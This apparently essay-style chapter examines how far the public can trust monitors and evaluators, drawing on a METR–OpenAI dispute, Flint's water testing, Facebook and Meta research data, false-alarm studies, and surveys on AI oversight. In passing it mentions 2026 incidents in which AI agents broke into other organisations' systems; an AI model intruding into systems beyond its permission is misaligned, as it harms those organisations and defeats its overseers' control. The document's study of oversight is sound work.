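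The three letter writers said that colleagues were already afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, and nobody has measured the effect independently. It would be hard to measure, because an employee who decides not to mention something to METR leaves no record. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and it included METR in its November pilot.

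OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in its staff following the agreed channels. A company that can't rely on them to do so will give evaluators less access, and a monitor that accepts leaked material risks losing access to everything else. Both sides would be better protected by a written list of what employees may discuss, and by a rule that the company must give its reasons in writing to an outside arbitrator before it punishes someone for talking to an evaluator.

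### Flint: a monitor that dropped its own evidence

Sometimes people stop trusting an official monitor because of its own conduct. In April 2014, the state-appointed emergency manager of Flint, Michigan, switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money. State officials did not require the treatment that stops water from corroding lead pipes. Residents soon complained of rashes and foul, discoloured water. In October, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. The state continued to call the water safe.

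Under the federal rule, a city must act if more than a tenth of its samples contain over 15 parts per billion of lead. In the first half of 2015, Flint had 71 samples, and a tenth of them contained more than about 18 parts per billion. State officials then had the city leave out two samples with high readings. One came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, who had been pressing the city about her children's health, and they excluded it because the house had a water filter. Without those two, the official figure fell to 11, and the city passed. That July, a spokesman for the state's environmental agency told anyone worried about lead to relax.

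Residents did their own monitoring with Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech. His team sent out 300 testing kits, residents returned more than 250, and the results showed a serious lead problem. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, then found that the share of young children with raised blood lead levels had roughly doubled since the switch, from 2.4% to 4.9%. The state disputed her figures for several days before accepting them. Flint went back to its old water supply in October 2015.

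The officials had the evidence but failed to disclose it when they dropped the two samples, and they didn't believe the residents' warnings. The state has since paid for filters and years of bottled water, the city has replaced nearly 11,000 lead pipes, and residents have won a $626 million settlement. The water has met the federal standard since 2016, yet many people in Flint still won't drink it. They disbelieve a reassurance that is probably true because the same kind of official gave them the earlier, false one.

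### Facebook's data and Meta's election study

Two projects at Facebook lost trust in a less dramatic way, although the academics in both were honest and independent of the company's money.

In 2018 Facebook agreed to an arrangement called Social Science One, designed by the political scientist Gary King and the lawyer Nathaniel Persily. Academics would choose which researchers got data, charitable foundations would fund those researchers, and Facebook would have no say over what they published. After long delays, Facebook released a dataset in 2020 about 38 million web links shared on the site. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset's figures did not match a report Facebook had just published about its most popular content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings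 it could not easily classify.

By then, researchers had spent more than a year on analyses they had to redo or abandon. The arrangement covered selection, payment and publication but had no check on whether the data were complete, so it failed at the first step, detection. Facebook called it a technical error, apologised and promised corrected data. Giglietto caught the error only because a second, separate source of the same figures happened to exist. A monitor should get such a source before it publishes, if it can. For example, the claimants' union could compare the office's monthly total of investigations with the number of letters its members receive.

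Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) started a study with 17 outside academics. The academics took no money from the company, published their plans before they saw the results, and had the final say over the text of their main papers. In one experiment, they replaced consenting users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months. The change had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

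The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed it from the start. In *Independence by permission*, which *Science* published in 2023 alongside the first results, he judged the research rigorous but advised against using the project as a model. Meta's staff controlled the data and knew what was available. The academics could request only what they knew about, and they learned of some options late or by chance.

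His worry gained support a year later, when Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of unreliable news in its standard feed. For part of the period, the experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a standard feed that carried less unreliable news than usual. The comparison was accurate for those months but could not show what the algorithm did in normal times, although Meta's public statements had encouraged people to read the results that way. The weak step here was disclosure, since few readers knew what Meta had changed. Appointing Wagner was the project's best safeguard because he could tell everyone how little control the academics had, even though he couldn't give them more. Meta also agreed to let other researchers use the study's data through an archive at the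 University of Michigan, where they can check the published analyses but can't run new experiments.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

After a case like Flint, a monitor might decide to warn about every suspicion. The usual objection is that people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on weather warnings. About 70% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs in the area and period the warning covers.

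Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the researchers could not measure.

Studies that ask people about their own behaviour tend to find a smaller effect from false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened the area in the summer of 1996, and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether people left for the second. A 2019 survey of more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern US, by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, found no sign that people in counties with more false tornado alarms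 protected themselves less.

An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt roads based on overnight forecasts. More false alarms made the volunteers trust the forecasts slightly less and follow the advice slightly less often. Giving them the probability of freezing along with the advice improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

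Probabilities would help a monitor of AI systems for the same reason. Acting on a warning is more disruptive for some recipients than for others, so each needs to know how likely the problem is before deciding what to do. If the union thinks there is a 10% chance that the software treats single parents unfairly, an analyst at the office should spend an afternoon checking, but the city shouldn't suspend the software for 40,000 claimants on that basis.

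Explaining a false alarm afterwards also seems to matter. In a 2000 review of 20 years of research on hazard warnings, John Sorensen concluded that false alarms do not make people less likely to respond if they understand why the alarm was false. His conclusion rests mainly on case studies, and a trial that randomly gave some people an explanation would be better evidence. But explaining takes little effort. If the office's records show no bias against single parents in the software, the union could publish that result as prominently as the original warning, with the reason for its suspicion and the number of cases behind it.

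After a tornado warning, people can see for themselves whether a tornado came. When a company says that a warning about its AI model was wrong, the public may have no way to check, so a true warning that the company denies looks much like a false alarm.

### Trusting a monitor too much

People can also trust a monitor more than it deserves, sometimes against its wishes. By 2024, METR had worked with leading AI companies on early evaluations of their models, and many people assumed that it officially oversaw them. METR publicly clarified that it had done the work under confidentiality agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs, so people should not take its silence as evidence that it had found nothing alarming. Its staff worried about "safety-washing", in which a company looks safer because a respected outsider is associated with it.

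METR has much better access now than it did then, but the risk may have grown as well. Evaluators who work inside a company look more like official inspectors than a few researchers with a login did. A minister who believes METR is overseeing Anthropic may see less need for a regulator with the power to order changes.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, not only a verdict. She thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Investigators today are making a series of scientific judgement calls, and readers should be able to disagree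 with them.

She expects three benefits. AI companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private because of the law and their rivalry. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

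The third benefit is the closest to what O'Neill asks for, since it gives people grounds to trust one monitor and not another. But it works directly only for readers who can follow the evidence. Most claimants, and most ministers, would have to rely on experts with no stake in the report to read it for them. This is still better than relying on the evaluator alone, provided such experts exist and do read it. O'Neill has warned that publishing more information doesn't help people who can't assess it, and that it may give a false impression of openness.

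Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the breach described its methods but left out its code and analysis prompts. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of her standard, so readers should give its verdict less weight, however much they trust the people who wrote it.

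### Whom does the public trust to oversee AI?

Surveys suggest that people prefer independent experts to either companies or governments, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 US adults, spring 2025 | Who should run safety tests of AI systems | 72% favoured independent experts, well ahead of government and companies |
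| Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center, same survey | The same people | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | Adults in 25 countries, spring 2025 | Trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively | 55% in the median country; 44% in the US |
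| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | 3,513 UK residents, late 2024 | Whether governments or regulators should be able to stop the use of an AI product that could cause serious harm | 88% thought this important |

Pew's two results for the American government look different partly because one survey asked about degrees of "confidence" and the other about "trust". People with little confidence in the government can still want it to be involved. The British respondents wanted regulators to have a power that few respondents could have seen anyone use. All of these surveys predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and opinions may have changed since.

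"Independent experts" is an attractive phrase, and respondents didn't have to consider who would choose or pay the experts. They might feel differently about a consulting firm with a billion-dollar partnership. The questions covered only experts, governments and companies, so they don't show how people would rate a claimants' union or a patients' group.

People may trust a monitor more if it shares their background. Mansbridge thought this likely where a group has reason to mistrust those in power. The best experimental evidence comes from medicine. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani opened a temporary clinic in Oakland, California, and randomly assigned more than 600 Black men to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. Each man first chose which free preventive tests he wanted after seeing only a photo of his doctor, and the doctor's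 race made no difference. The men could change their choices after meeting their doctors, and those with a Black doctor became much more likely to accept each test, especially the ones that required a needle.

The difference came from meeting the doctor, since seeing a photo of someone who looked like them was not enough. The men with Black doctors also talked to them more about their own health problems. The trial had only 14 doctors, so some of the effect may come from their individual manner, and agreeing to a blood test is a different decision from telling a monitor about undeclared wages. But the result suggests that a benefits office that wants claimants to speak more freely would need to have a former claimant meet with them, and would gain little from only putting her picture on its monitoring panel's website.
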